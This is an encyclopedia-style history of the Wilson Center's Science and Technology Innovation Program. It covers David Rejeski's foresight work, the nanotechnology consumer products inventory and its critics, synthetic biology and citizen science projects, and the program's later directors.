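# The Wilson Center's Science and Technology Innovation Program: origins, leadership and the turn to AI

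## What was the Science and Technology Innovation Program, and what did it grow out of?

The Science and Technology Innovation Program (STIP) was the technology policy group of the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a think tank in Washington, D.C. Its staff studied new technologies, from engineered organisms to artificial intelligence, and tried to show people in government what decisions they would have to make about them. The group took its name in 2009. It grew out of a small project on long-term thinking in government that David Rejeski, a former environmental and White House official, had run at the Center since the early 2000s. The program lasted until the Center ended its programming in April 2025.

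### The Wilson Center and its money

Congress created the Wilson Center in 1968 as the official memorial to President Woodrow Wilson, a place where scholars and officials could work on the same questions. It had to be nonpartisan and offer a neutral forum for debate. The Center began within the Smithsonian Institution and later ran under its own board, which by law included the Secretary of State, the Librarian of Congress and several other senior officials.

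The Wilson Center had both public and private funding. In its *Budget Justification for the Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), the Center's president, Mark Green, asked Congress for $14.1 million, compared with the $15 million it had received for fiscal 2023. About a third of the staff were federal employees, and the Center paid the rest from its trust fund. It also raised donations restricted to particular programs, mostly from foundations. By then the Center listed STIP as one of thirteen programs and institutes, and most of the others covered a country or a region.

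The appropriation paid for security, administration, outreach and part of the fellowship program, while research on a given subject usually needed a donor interested in it. Lee Hamilton, the Center's director at the time, told Congress in the *Budget Justifications for the Fiscal Year 2008* (2007) that donors often wanted their gifts to go to specific initiatives, and that unrestricted money was "the toughest money to raise".

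Rejeski's group, then called the Foresight and Governance Project, depended on grants more heavily than its neighbors did. The accounts for fiscal 2006 allow a comparison with some of them:

| Program | Income from outside the appropriation | Federal appropriation | Appropriation as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight and Governance Project | $1,326,000 | $15,000 | 1% |
| Kennan Institute (Russia and its neighbors) | $4,511,000 | $329,000 | 7% |
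| Comparative Urban Studies Project | $164,000 | $40,000 | 20% |
| European studies programs | $564,000 | $385,000 | 41% |
| International Security Studies | $768,000 | $929,000 | 55% |

The Kennan Institute and the European programs got part of their outside income from State Department grants. The table leaves out shared costs such as administration, which the appropriation helped to cover. But Rejeski's project received almost no direct funding from Congress, and he expected none in the following two years. The project ended fiscal 2006 with $152,000, less than six weeks of spending at that year's rate.

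The project had so little in reserve that it could work at length only on what a funder would pay for. In 2005 the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large philanthropy, granted $3 million over two years for a Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies under Rejeski. That averages $1.5 million a year, about as much as the whole Foresight and Governance Project took in. Nanotechnology was one of four technical fields that the Foresight and Governance Project followed, alongside genetics, computation, and gaming and simulation, but it was the only one with a grant of that size. The Lounsbery Foundation paid for some of the work on games, including a prototype about the national budget.

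By 2024 the Wilson Center disclosed every gift of $1,000 or more and asked its board to approve any money from a foreign government. It argued that its charter and appropriation protected its independence. Disclosure and board approval can limit who funds the Center, but they don't bring in money for a subject that nobody wants to fund.

### Rejeski and the Foresight and Governance Project

Before joining the Center, Rejeski had spent part of his career on how government looks ahead. He had a degree in industrial design and graduate degrees in public administration and environmental design. According to the Wilson Center's staff biography, *David Rejeski*, he had founded an energy conservation nonprofit in the late 1970s and worked for public agencies in Hamburg for four years. The European Forum Alpbach's *David Rejeski* dates his leadership of the Future Studies Unit at the Environmental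 Protection Agency (EPA) to 1991–1994. He then spent four years as a policy analyst in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, and two years running a task force on environmental technology at the White House Council on Environmental Quality.

Rejeski moved to the Wilson Center in 2000. His first post there may have been special assistant to the director, a job listed without dates on his Island Press author page, *David Rejeski*. When the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies posted its own page about him, also titled *David Rejeski*, in 2005 at the earliest, he had directed the Foresight and Governance Project for four years, so he probably took charge in 2001 or soon after. He signed a book chapter based on remarks from April 2002 as the project's director. It is unclear whether he founded the project or took it over.

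Its purpose, as the Center described it to Congress, was to spot emerging technological, social and economic issues that would matter for policy, and to make government better at long-term planning. Rejeski's staff worked with EPA offices on the environmental effects of new technologies. They also looked for new ways to do technology assessment, the organized study of a technology's likely social, legal, economic and environmental effects.

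Congress once had its own body for that, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied subjects from agriculture and alternative fuels to waste management until Congress closed it on September 29, 1995. In *Has Futurism Failed?*, Rejeski and Olson (2006) write that Congress suspected the office of a liberal bias and of practicing "technology arrestment". Both men regretted the closure, so this is one side's account.

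The Foresight and Governance Project later published three essays on what might follow OTA, by the policy scholars Michael Rodemeyer, Daniel Sarewitz and James Wilsdon. In the Wilson Center's announcement, *The Future of Technology Assessment*, Rejeski said the issue "did not die when we closed the doors" of OTA. Since the closure, scientists had sequenced the human genome and government had launched a multibillion-dollar nanotechnology effort. Legislators still had to decide what to do about cloning, stem cells and brain scanning, now without OTA's help.

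The project had an income of $1.3 million and no official client, so it could hardly replace OTA. It had to find its own audience in Congress and partly succeeded, as the nanotechnology work led to testimony before the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

### The case for foresight

The argument behind the project is clearest in Rejeski's 2002 chapter, *S&T Challenges in the 21st Century*. Rejeski wrote that ordinary government planning works only when change is predictable, problems fit inside a department, side effects are small, disturbances die down rather than grow, and the world changes no faster than the agency that deals with it. He thought that science and technology now broke these conditions, and he sorted the resulting problems by speed.

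He estimated that the public and politicians overlook most things that change by less than about four percent a year. The number of years a quantity takes to double is roughly 70 divided by its yearly percentage growth, so American carbon emissions, then rising at slightly over three percent a year, would double in less than 25 years. But political appointees stayed only two years on average. Emissions would rise by six or seven percent in that time, and an appointee could easily leave the problem to a successor.

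Other changes are too fast to catch. His example was Moore's law, the observation that computer chip performance doubles every 18 to 24 months. (He counted 37 doublings between 1965 and about 2014, but even at one every 18 months there is only time for about 33.) He also included sudden jumps, such as a tenfold increase in the rate of genome sequencing, and tipping points, where a system crosses a threshold and may not come back.

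Rejeski then borrowed the idea of "clockspeed" from Charles Fine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An organization's clockspeed is the rate at which it can change its products, structure and ways of thinking. Rejeski claimed that thirty years earlier, government had run at about the same clockspeed as the industries it dealt with. Now many of them were much faster, and the slower party ends up adapting to a world that the faster ones shape. One remedy was to speed up parts of government. He pointed to In-Q-Tel, the venture fund that the Central Intelligence Agency set up to gain access to new information technology, which reviewed over 900 business plans and funded 23 companies in its first two and a half years. The other remedy was to detect problems earlier, but he complained that government had been dismantling its means of doing so, including OTA.

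The point about compounding is simple arithmetic and holds up. The comparison of clockspeeds is weaker. Rejeski gave only approximate speeds for each sector and no measurement of the earlier parity, and he based his four percent threshold on a handful of cases such as electricity and drug prices. A skeptic could also accept all of this and still conclude that an office producing forecasts is a waste of money, because forecasts will mostly be wrong if the world moves that fast and that unpredictably.

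Four years later, Rejeski and Robert Olson of the Institute for Alternative Futures answered this objection and conceded much of it. In their account, the study of the future became a serious field after the Second World War, at the RAND think tank and its offshoots, but futurists oversold it. The field did well in Washington in the 1970s. By 1975 the Congressional Research Service had five analysts working on long-term issues, and President Carter later ordered a report on the world in 2000 that sold 1.5 million copies. But the leisure society that some futurists had promised never arrived, and too many forecasts matched the forecaster's politics. Confidence in public planning also fell after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980. The Research Service lost its futures group in the early 1980s, over a decade before OTA closed.

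Rejeski and Olson preferred scenario planning to prediction. In scenario planning, an organization works through several plausible futures, decides what it would do in each, and learns to recognize early signs of the one that is arriving. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell did this around 1970. It took seriously the possibility of a break in supplies from the Middle East, and it had diversified its sources before the embargo of 1973–74. Rejeski and Olson favored this approach partly because of research on complex systems, where a small disturbance can have large effects that no trend line will reveal.

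This is a fair reply to the skeptic, because preparation can help even when every forecast is wrong. But the evidence is thin. Shell is one company, and the essay doesn't count the firms that wrote scenarios and gained nothing. Think tanks also rely almost entirely on persuasion, and Rejeski and Olson admitted that persuading others to prepare is much harder than writing scenarios, which is perhaps the easiest part of the work.

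In June 2008 Rejeski and three co-authors published recommendations to the next president for changing OSTP, where Rejeski had once worked. *OSTP 2.0* (Bond, Schaefer and colleagues, 2008) drew on more than 60 interviews and discussions. It called for a science adviser of cabinet rank, appointed at the same time as the cabinet, and a full set of four associate directors, one of whom would also serve on the staff of the National Security Council.

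The office had no direct control over the roughly $142 billion that the government spent on research and development that year, so it depended heavily on working with the White House budget office. The paper proposed that the two offices send agencies a joint memorandum on the president's priorities early in each budget cycle. It also called for some permanent staff, so that expertise would survive a change of administration, and for money to commission studies of emerging issues. Those studies would have given the White House a little of the kind of analysis that Congress lost when OTA closed.

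These proposals are far more concrete than the 2002 chapter, and a new president could have adopted most of them. They also came largely from insiders. The interviewees included former science advisers such as Neal Lane and William Graham, who knew how the office worked and were unlikely to argue for reducing its influence.

### The change of name

*OSTP 2.0* appeared under the name of the Foresight and Governance Project, and Rejeski was still called the project's director well into the following year. He had that title when he moderated an event on March 25, 2009, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Synthetic Biology* (2009), and again in July, in the agenda for the National Academies' *Opportunities and Challenges in the Emerging Field of Synthetic Biology* (2009). On October 30, the blogger Darlene Cavalier (2009) captioned a photograph of him as director of the "Science,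 Technology and Innovation Program", slightly different from the name the program kept.

The new name therefore probably came into use between July and October 2009. The Center may have made the change slightly earlier, since conference organizers sometimes copy an old title. No founding document has surfaced that would settle the date.

Later biographies are unreliable on the program's name because they apply the new name to earlier years. The European Forum Alpbach lists Rejeski as director of STIP "since 2000", and SOIF's *David Rejeski* credits him with 15 years in the post. The Center's website also now shows STIP's name beneath the old announcement about technology assessment. STIP could also be confused with STAGE (Science, Technology, America and the Global Economy), a separate program at the Center. According to the Wilson Center's *Innovation is Key to Competing in the Global Economy*,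 STAGE covered the effect of science and technology on the economies and politics of key countries. The budget papers for fiscal 2008 list it separately from Rejeski's project.

STIP kept the director and much of the subject matter of the Foresight and Governance Project, but its stated mission was different. The earlier project had set out to make government plan better. The Wilson Center biography of Rejeski gives STIP's mission as exploring the frontier of science and technology and bringing new tools to the policy problems that arise there, with no mention of government planning. By then, foundations had been paying for work on particular technologies for years, and the new name suited that work better than the old one.

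## What did the program do under David Rejeski?

Rejeski's staff approached each new technology in much the same way. They mapped who was working on it, counted products and public funding, polled people about it, looked for gaps in regulation, and took their findings to officials. They did this extensively for nanotechnology from 2005 and for synthetic biology from 2008. The nanotechnology work began while the group was still called the Foresight and Governance Project and continued under the new name.

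### Nanotechnology and its risks

On April 27, 2005, the Wilson Center and the Pew Charitable Trusts announced the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which started with a $3 million grant from Pew (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2005). Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometers, where familiar substances such as carbon and gold can take on new properties. A human hair is about 100,000 nanometers wide. Pew already supported similar projects on reproductive genetics and agricultural biotechnology. The project's advisory board included the editor of *Science*, a DuPont vice president who had been second in command at the EPA, and a research director from Hewlett-Packard. In 2007 Pew renewed its support with another $3 million over two years, according to the Wilson Center's *The Promise of Nanotechnology*.

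The staff began by compiling an inventory of research into nanotechnology's risks. They released it in November 2005, and a little over a year later it listed more than 200 projects from eight countries or regions. In comments to the federal office that coordinates nanotechnology research, Rejeski (2007) used the inventory to estimate that the government had spent $11 million in 2005 on work highly relevant to the risks of engineered nanomaterials. Officials had claimed substantially more. The difference depends partly on which studies count as relevant, and Rejeski conceded that the inventory was only as good as the information his staff could get.

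Andrew Maynard, the project's chief science adviser, thought the field needed at least $100 million over two years, more than four times the 2005 rate. Rejeski also objected to where the money went. The government estimated that in 2006 the National Science Foundation accounted for nearly 60 percent of spending on risk research, and the EPA and the federal institute for workplace safety together for only 18 percent, although their job was to protect people and the environment.

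Maynard and 13 other scientists then published a list of research goals with deadlines in *Nature*. For example, they wanted instruments to measure exposure in air and water within three to ten years, and ways to test toxicity within five to fifteen. The Republican chairman of the House Science Committee and its senior Democrat said the paper should "eliminate any remaining excuses for inaction" and asked agencies to budget for the research. This is better evidence of influence than most of what the project claimed for itself, though the two legislators' praise did not itself provide any funding.

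Other reports dealt with regulation. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Project Press Releases* for January 2006 announced a study by J. Clarence Davies, a former EPA official who wanted a new approach to oversight. A year later Mark Greenwood, another former EPA official, wrote another. In July 2007 EPA decided to keep judging case by case whether a nanoscale material was a "new" chemical under the main American law on toxic substances. The staff called this a missed opportunity in that month's *Project Press Releases*. They praised the Food and Drug Administration, whose task force on nanotechnology had, in Rejeski's words, "scored the first run in the first inning".

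### The consumer products inventory

The project's best-known work was an inventory of nanotechnology consumer products. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *First-Ever Nanotechnology Consumer Products Inventory Accessible to Public* (2006) dates its launch to March 10, 2006, when it listed 212 products. The federal government then accepted an estimate of about 80. The Wilson Center later dated the inventory to 2007, but the launch announcement shows that this is wrong. A static list of 54 products had existed since 2005.

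The new list included products ranging from face creams to hockey sticks. It relied on manufacturers' claims, mostly on English-language websites, and the staff did not test any products. They had few alternatives, because American law did not generally require companies to report or label engineered nanomaterials. *Engineered Nanoparticles in Consumer Products* describes one exception, a September 2010 EPA rule on carbon nanotubes. It also quotes Maynard, by then at the University of Michigan, on companies that had begun to drop the word "nano" from their packaging and websites. The list could therefore miss those companies' products.

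The number of nanotechnology consumer products on the list reached 475 in June 2007 and 609 in April 2008, when the staff calculated that three or four new ones were appearing each week. Rejeski cited this figure to the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Consumer Products*, his example was Ace Silver Plus, one of nine nano toothpastes on the list. By August 2009 the list had more than 1,000 products, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotech-Enabled Consumer Products Top the 1,000 Mark* (2009).

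The staff projected close to 1,600 entries within another two years if the rate held. In an essay on the Wilson Center's website, Rejeski later fitted a straight line to the counts and projected 1,700 by 2013. This was odd, because he had argued a few years earlier that trend lines miss the changes that matter. He also used the length of the list as a measure of the market, although the staff removed no entries until 2009, so the total could only rise before then.

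Some of the trade press criticized the inventory from the start. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech consumer products inventory launched* quotes David Forman of *Small Times*, who feared in 2006 that the list would "muddy the waters" by putting very different products together. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reconsidering The One Thousand Nanotech Consumer Product Inventory*, Dexter Johnson asked why the staff listed every personal computer as a separate product when they could have listed the chips and disk drives inside. His question is fair, though he admitted to having spent five minutes on it.

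Communication researchers at North Carolina State University carried out the first careful test of the inventory. In a 2010 article, *Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies*, Berube, Searson and colleagues checked 391 entries that turned up in searches for carbon, gold, silver or iron. They could confirm that 49 percent were on sale. Another 20 percent were unavailable, and the status of the rest was unclear. About 39 percent came through companies that sold to other businesses, although the inventory was supposed to cover products that consumers could readily buy. One tennis racket maker insisted that its rackets contained no carbon nanoparticles.

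Berube and colleagues' criticism of the "iron" products was weaker. They found that 20 of the 23 seemed to contain no iron nanotechnology, but the group included flat irons and curling irons for hair, which a search for the word "iron" would naturally find. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this criticism. They judged the list, which hundreds of academic publications had already cited, "not wholly reliable" and warned against citing it as proof of how common nanotechnology had become. They accepted that consumers might still encounter a significant number of such products.

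The peer-reviewed paper *Nanotechnology in the real world* (Vance, Kuiken and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Wilson Center and Virginia Tech rebuilt the inventory. They surveyed 68 specialists about what the list needed, then added each product's nanomaterial, its purpose, how people might be exposed to it, and a rating of the evidence for the maker's claim. A product backed only by marketing got the default rating, "unsupported". The rating rose if the manufacturer supplied technical data such as particle sizes, rose again if a third party backed the data, and reached the top level if several scientific sources did. A separate category covered products that contained nanomaterials without advertising them.

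About 71 percent of products lacked enough information to support the claim that they contained nanomaterials, and only nine reached the top rating. The paper gives the 71 percent once as a share of all 1,814 products and once as a share of the 1,259 that the researchers rated. The researchers wrote that they had archived 34 percent of entries because the products had left the market or the claims could no longer be checked. Their yearly figures add up to 618 archived products, which is 34 percent of 1,814, so the total probably includes them and only about 1,200 products were still current.

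Vance and colleagues also invited the public to correct entries. People requested 557 accounts, but only about ten users from outside the research team and its circle suggested edits.

Rejeski and his colleague Todd Kuiken helped write the paper, so it was partly the program's own candid assessment of its work. The revision didn't verify most of the claims, but it let readers see which ones had support. The researchers also thought the inventory badly undercounted electronics, because phones and computers were full of chips with nanoscale parts but few manufacturers advertised this. The inventory recorded the use of nanotechnology as a selling point, which was still useful to a regulator deciding which products to test first.

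Others copied the idea. Japan's national institute for industrial science set up a similar inventory in 2007, and Danish consumer and environmental groups built one with a university in 2012. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *New Case Study Explores Influence of PEN Efforts* (2013) describes a study by Evan Michelson, who found that the project's analysis of consumer products had received more attention than anything else it did. *Assessing the societal implications of emerging technologies* (Loveridge, 2016), a review of Michelson's later book, points out that he had been a research associate at the project. Even so, he asked how the public can hold private organizations like the project to account if they take over work that Congress once did for itself.

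### Whether the project promoted nanotechnology

SourceWatch, a website that tracks lobbying and public relations, pointed to a 2005 Pew background paper in its entry *Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies*. In the paper, Pew hoped that risks would be small, that public confidence would stay high and that "these new technologies can flourish". SourceWatch took this as a determination to promote nanotechnology. Rejeski also used the word "flourish" in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Looking Back on the First Two Years*, arguing that nanotechnology would do so only with oversight that encouraged commercialization and earned consumers' trust. The project and the Grocery Manufacturers Association jointly sponsored case studies on food and packaging.

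The staff answered in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *About Us* that the project was "not an advocate either for, or against, particular nanotechnologies". Staff who were neutral about particular products could still want the field to succeed, and *Managing Safely The Gigantic Future of Very Small Things* (2007), in Pew's own Trust Magazine, described them as equally devoted to securing the benefits and addressing the concerns. But their demands for risk research and their criticism of EPA are hard to reconcile with simple promotion.

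The label "non-advocacy", which Rejeski used in his 2007 comments, is less convincing. In the same document he made policy demands, asking for a federal research strategy within three to four months and more money to carry it out.

### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biology applies engineering methods to living things, so that researchers can design organisms that, for instance, make a chemical or glow. The Synthetic Biology Project started in 2008 with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. The staff later raised more than $600,000 from other sources, including the European Union, the National Science Foundation, EPA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The main account of their work is a closing report that the Wilson Center (2016) published in February 2016, so most of the claims about the project's influence come from its own staff.

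They again started by mapping the field and counting public spending on it. From 2009 they plotted companies, universities and laboratories, and they produced what they called the first analysis of American government investment in the field, which they updated in 2015. Military funding had risen sharply. Research on risk and on ethical, legal and social questions came to 1 percent of federal spending or less, far below comparable efforts in the Human Genome Project and the national nanotechnology program. The percentage couldn't show how much such research would be enough, but it gave officials a figure for spending that, according to the staff, the government had no overall picture of.

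The product inventory followed the nanotechnology model and grew from 68 entries in 2012 to 108 in 2014. It included products approaching the market as well as those already on it, because the staff wanted to warn regulators early. The increase therefore doesn't show how many new products reached the shops or how much sales grew.

The most original part of the work concerned do-it-yourself biologists, who experiment in community laboratories and other places that the usual safety committees don't oversee. In 2011 the staff ran workshops in San Francisco and London where these biologists drafted voluntary codes of conduct. The American draft, which was short and general, asked them to share knowledge openly, adopt safe practices, respect the environment and use biotechnology only for peaceful purposes. In January 2013 the project launched something more practical, a website where amateurs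 could put questions to professional biosafety officers anonymously. They had asked more than 100 by the time of the closing report.

That year the project also surveyed do-it-yourself biologists, at 350 laboratories by its own count, about their backgrounds, facilities and work. The staff wanted to counter what they saw as sensational press coverage that exaggerated the amateurs' abilities and intentions. They published the answers as a rebuttal of seven myths about do-it-yourself biology and released the raw results. Their motive doesn't make the answers false, but people who expect suspicion may describe their work cautiously, and those doing something reckless had little reason to reply.

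Polling showed that little of this had reached the public. In a national survey published in March 2013, 23 percent of adults said they had heard some or a lot about synthetic biology, and no one in focus groups in 2011 and 2014 knew the subject. The closing report calls the 2013 survey the first statistically valid one of its kind in the country, but it also compares the result with earlier surveys and lists the project's own polls from 2008 and 2010. In May 2015 the staff polled Americans on editing genes that children would inherit, and many supported a moratorium on research in humans until safeguards were in place. According to the project, House Science Committee staff included the results in the papers for a committee hearing.

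To find gaps in regulation, the project commissioned lawyers at Bergeson and Campbell to trace how products such as engineered mosquitoes, biopesticides and glowing plants would pass through the American system. The staff also kept a scorecard of the government's progress on 18 recommendations about synthetic biology, which a presidential bioethics commission had made in 2010 and suggested carrying out within 18 months. The scorecard, released in 2012, showed that the administration had completed relatively few in that time, and by 2016 most remained unfulfilled. Members of the staff had testified before the commission while it was preparing its recommendations, so they had some stake in the result, though the list was public and easy for others to check.

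The staff advised a program of the Pentagon's research agency, gave input to the FBI and sat on a United Nations expert group. In 2012 the EPA asked them to host a meeting on testing engineered algae, and they wrote that the results "directly informed" the agency's effort to revise its rules in 2015. They also wrote that some of their suggestions appeared in a White House memorandum on biotechnology regulation. Both claims are plausible and specific enough to test against government records. They made a broader claim, which the Wilson Center repeated on its website, that the project was "often the first to anticipate, identify, and address emerging risks". The closing report cites press headlines, advisory posts and nearly 68,000 downloads as evidence, but these show only that people noticed the work, not that it made anything safer.

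### Citizens and technology assessment

By 2010 Rejeski had concluded from years of polls and focus groups that ordinary people, once informed, raised issues that experts missed. He wrote this in the preface to *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove, 2010), the first numbered report under the program's new name. The report proposed a successor to OTA, the assessment office that Congress had closed.

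Richard Sclove thought OTA had done rigorous work and given good value, but he didn't want to restore it unchanged. Its studies typically took two years. It had sometimes encouraged the belief that policy analysis could be objective, when value judgments shape every study. It also never developed a way to gather the informed views of laypeople. European agencies had done so through participatory technology assessment, in which a representative group of citizens learns about a technology, discusses it and reports a judgment. The process usually took 2 to 12 months. American universities and nonprofits had tried such methods at least 16 times.

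The new body could have been an agency of Congress, which would have given it standing and some influence from the first day. But Sclove expected the agency's staff to avoid risks because they would remember what had happened to OTA, and few in Congress knew anything about citizen participation. He preferred, at least in the short run, a network of universities, science museums and policy groups that could choose its own subjects and also work for the executive branch and the states. The weakness of such a network is that nobody in government has to listen to it.

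The network already had a name, Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST), and the Wilson Center hosted its launch along with the report in April 2010. *Reinventing Technology Assessment for the 21st Century* lists STIP among the founding partners, with the Museum of Science in Boston, Arizona State University, ScienceCheerleader and the Loka Institute. Sclove had founded the Loka Institute, and Darlene Cavalier of ScienceCheerleader had encouraged the study and conducted interviews for it. The report describes the drawbacks of both options, but its comparison was hardly disinterested, because it recommended a body that its author's institute and its publisher were about to join.

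ECAST's first large project was the American part of a consultation on biodiversity that the Danish Board of Technology organized in 25 countries on September 15, 2012. ECAST's *History* lists the four American sites as Boston, Washington, Denver and Phoenix. In each of four rounds, participants watched a five-minute film, discussed two or three multiple-choice questions for 45 minutes and then voted.

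The organizers reported the results at the Wilson Center that December and were frank about the problems. According to ECAST's *Technology Assessment and Public Participation* (2012), about 60 percent of the American participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 28 percent in the census figures. People on the political right were badly underrepresented. The press paid little attention, and the organizers said they still needed an independent evaluation. Delegates to the United Nations biodiversity convention adopted a decision encouraging support for such consultations, but it didn't commit any government to the citizens' recommendations.

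Rejeski had anticipated the difficulty. In Scientific American's *Citizen Science, Citizen Policy*, he said that talk of public engagement had "not moved very far beyond the rhetoric", and that it was hard to run on a national scale and to connect to policy decisions. ECAST partly addressed the problem of scale, and later held deliberations on space missions and on climate and energy.

### Rejeski's departure

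Rejeski was still on staff in February 2016, when he appeared in the team photograph in the synthetic biology report. The Environmental Law Institute's *ELI Welcomes Dave Rejeski to lead a new initiative on* (2016), a notice from that May, still called him director of STIP and announced that he would join the institute in September to work on technology and environmental law. He probably left between May and September 2016, after about 16 years at the Center. By then the program was also working on 3-D printing, video games and citizen science. He remained affiliated with the Wilson Center, which lists him as a Global Fellow and former director of the program.

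## Who led the program after Rejeski, and what did each of them do?

Meg King and then Kellee Wicker directed STIP after Rejeski. It is unclear who ran the program immediately after he left in 2016, and this gap may have lasted as long as three years. Anne Bowser and Elizabeth Newbury led some of its best-known work in this period, but the Wilson Center does not list either as director.

### The order of directors

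| Person | Title | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| David Rejeski | Director of STIP | 2009 to mid-2016 |
| Unknown | Director or acting director | From mid-2016 |
| Meg King | Director of STIP | In post by about autumn 2019 |
| Kellee Wicker | Director of STIP | Appointed between March 2021 and 2023 |
| Anne Bowser | Deputy Director and Director of Innovation, STIP | Director of Innovation by November 2018 |
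| Elizabeth Newbury | Director of the Serious Games Initiative and Senior Program Associate, STIP | Unknown |

Before King took over the program, she was an adviser to the Center's president and director of its Digital Futures Project, according to an earlier biography, the World Economic Forum's *Meg King*. The Wilson Center's *A Year of Insight and Impact* (2018), which covers the year to September 2018, still lists that project and STIP as two units training congressional staff together. The next annual report, *A Year of Insight and Impact* (2019), credits STIP alone for the seminars on AI.

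The 2019 report also mentions a podcast episode on deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI. The episode was probably the Wilson Center's *It's Meg King... or Maybe It's a Deepfake*, which introduces King as director of STIP, so she had probably taken over by the autumn of 2019. She could have taken over much earlier, since one person can run two units.

Two other people held senior titles in the program around this time, though neither title covered the whole program. Eleonore Pauwels directed an Anticipatory Intelligence Lab within STIP, according to FPRI's *Eleonore Pauwels*, and Bowser was director of innovation. The Center's biographies and annual reports list no acting director after Rejeski or between King and Wicker.

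It seems most likely that Wicker was appointed in late 2021 or 2022. The Wilson Center's press release on her appointment is undated, but it quotes Mark Green as president, and he joined the Center around March 2021. The American Democracy Summit's *Kellee Wicker* gave her title as director in 2023. The release also shares several sentences with the Center's budget request of March 2022, and the Center had dropped most of them from the request by the following March, though organizations do reuse old text.

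### Meg King's background in security

King came to the program from security policy. She worked from 2008 to 2011 for the chair of the House subcommittee on intelligence and terrorism risk. According to the Wilson Center's *Meg King*, she negotiated the House introduction of the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, key parts of which became law in 2015. The Center also credits her with steering the Reducing Over-Classification Act to passage in 2010. Many people work on any bill, so it's hard to tell how much she contributed to either one.

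She then moved to the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, which helps other countries secure dangerous weapons and materials. There she developed the strategy for a new program in sub-Saharan Africa to address physical and digital security gaps in high-risk facilities. In 2015, while Rejeski still ran STIP, she founded the Wilson Center's Technology Labs, the seminar series for government staff. Her work as director included projects on North American competitiveness and on infrastructure that depends on space technology.

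The program's stated purpose changed after Rejeski left. The Wilson Center's *FY2017 Budget Justification*, written shortly before his departure, gave the program's subjects as synthetic biology, do-it-yourself biology, citizen science, 3-D printing and games. The Center's *Budget Justifications for the Fiscal Year 2023* (2022) described STIP as studying how emerging technologies would affect international relations, with AI, 5G mobile networks and space as its main examples.

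This suited a director with King's experience. It also brought STIP closer to the rest of the Center, where most programs studied a country or region. But her dates as director are too uncertain to show that the change was her idea. The program also kept its work on citizen science and games.

### Anne Bowser, citizen science and open hardware

Citizen science is research in which members of the public collect or analyze data. STIP began working on it under Rejeski in the Commons Lab, which Lea Shanley founded and directed from 2011 to 2014, according to the Wilson Center's *Lea Shanley*. The Sloan Foundation, which also paid for most of the synthetic biology work, supported the lab. In 2015 the lab's staff hosted Washington's first Science Hack Day and developed guidance on who owns the intellectual property when volunteers contribute to research.

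The lab also published a report on the legal obstacles that federal agencies face when they use citizen science. The Antideficiency Act restricts an agency's freedom to accept unpaid work, and the Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people. The Wilson Center later told Congress that its analysis had shown agencies how to comply with both laws. The work was useful, although the Center did not name any agency that had started a project because of it.

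Bowser joined the Commons Lab as a research assistant while a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, according to the University of Waterloo's *Anne Bowser*. Her dissertation was about Floracaching, a mobile app that made a game of recording plants and sent the data to an existing database, Project Budburst. According to her CV, she studied how to design the app so that college students would want to contribute.

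Her work at the Center then became more international. She supported the Citizen Science Global Partnership, a new organization that the Center also helped between 2017 and 2020. In 2018 she co-wrote a report on using volunteers to track mosquitoes that carry disease.

Her most ambitious project was Earth Challenge 2020, which was meant to become the world's largest coordinated citizen science campaign. The Wilson Center lists three technologies that Bowser's team was designing for it:

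- a data standard, meaning an agreed format that lets researchers combine observations from different projects
- a mobile app
- an open data platform, where anyone could get at the data

The standard was probably the hardest part, because separate projects often record similar things in different ways. Bowser had already worked on this problem in 2017, when she co-wrote a report for the Citizen Science Association's working group on data and metadata, which describes how and where data was collected.

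There is little evidence that the campaign reached the size it aimed for. In November 2018, the Wilson Center's *Earth Challenge 2020* (2018) already called it "the world's largest coordinated citizen science campaign", but Bowser's biography, which lists work from 2021, still says the project "seeks to become" that. Neither source gives a count of volunteers or observations. The open science section of the Center's March 2022 request to Congress does not mention Earth Challenge, which would be surprising if the campaign had broken a record.

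Bowser's second aim depended less on size. She treated designing the tools as research in itself, and hoped to learn how a volunteer project can help with a local problem and also supply data for national and global monitoring. A campaign that fell short of its target could still have answered that question. Evidence of success would be other projects adopting the standard or researchers using the data, but the Center reported neither.

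The program later extended this work to open scientific hardware, meaning instruments whose designs are public so that anyone can build, repair or change them. Under the name THING Tank, staff studied whether low-cost, open devices could speed up research and give more people access to it. Alison Parker, who had promoted citizen science at the EPA before joining STIP, worked on this with Bowser. Their publications covered data quality in inexpensive tools, the prospects for producing open hardware at scale, and small satellites called CubeSats.

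The Center's treatment of 3-D printing shifted from risks to benefits, both of which can be reasonable subjects. Under Rejeski, STIP had a project, supported by the National Science Foundation, that looked for risks 3-D printing might pose to health and the environment. In the 2022 budget request, the Center mentioned only benefits, recommending the technology as a way to accelerate research and support a "Made in America agenda".

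Bowser left STIP at an unknown date and, according to NatureServe's *Anne Bowser*, became chief executive of that conservation organization.

### The Serious Games Initiative

The Serious Games Initiative also dates from Rejeski's time. SourceWatch's *Serious Games Initiative* lists him as director and Ben Sawyer as co-director. Their stated goal was to use computer game design and technology to make new tools for policy education, exploration and management. SOIF's biography of Rejeski credits him with co-founding the wider "Serious Games movement" in 2003 and the organization Games for Change in 2004. The initiative probably started around then. Rejeski's group was already working on a game about the national budget in the mid-2000s, so the Center understated the initiative's age when it called it "decade-old" in 2022.

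Games fitted Rejeski's earlier argument for foresight because they let a player try a decision, see the result and try another, whereas a forecast gives only one future. He later wrote about using "playable models" to deal with complexity, in a publication with Heather Chaplin and Robert Olson, his co-author on the failures of futurism.

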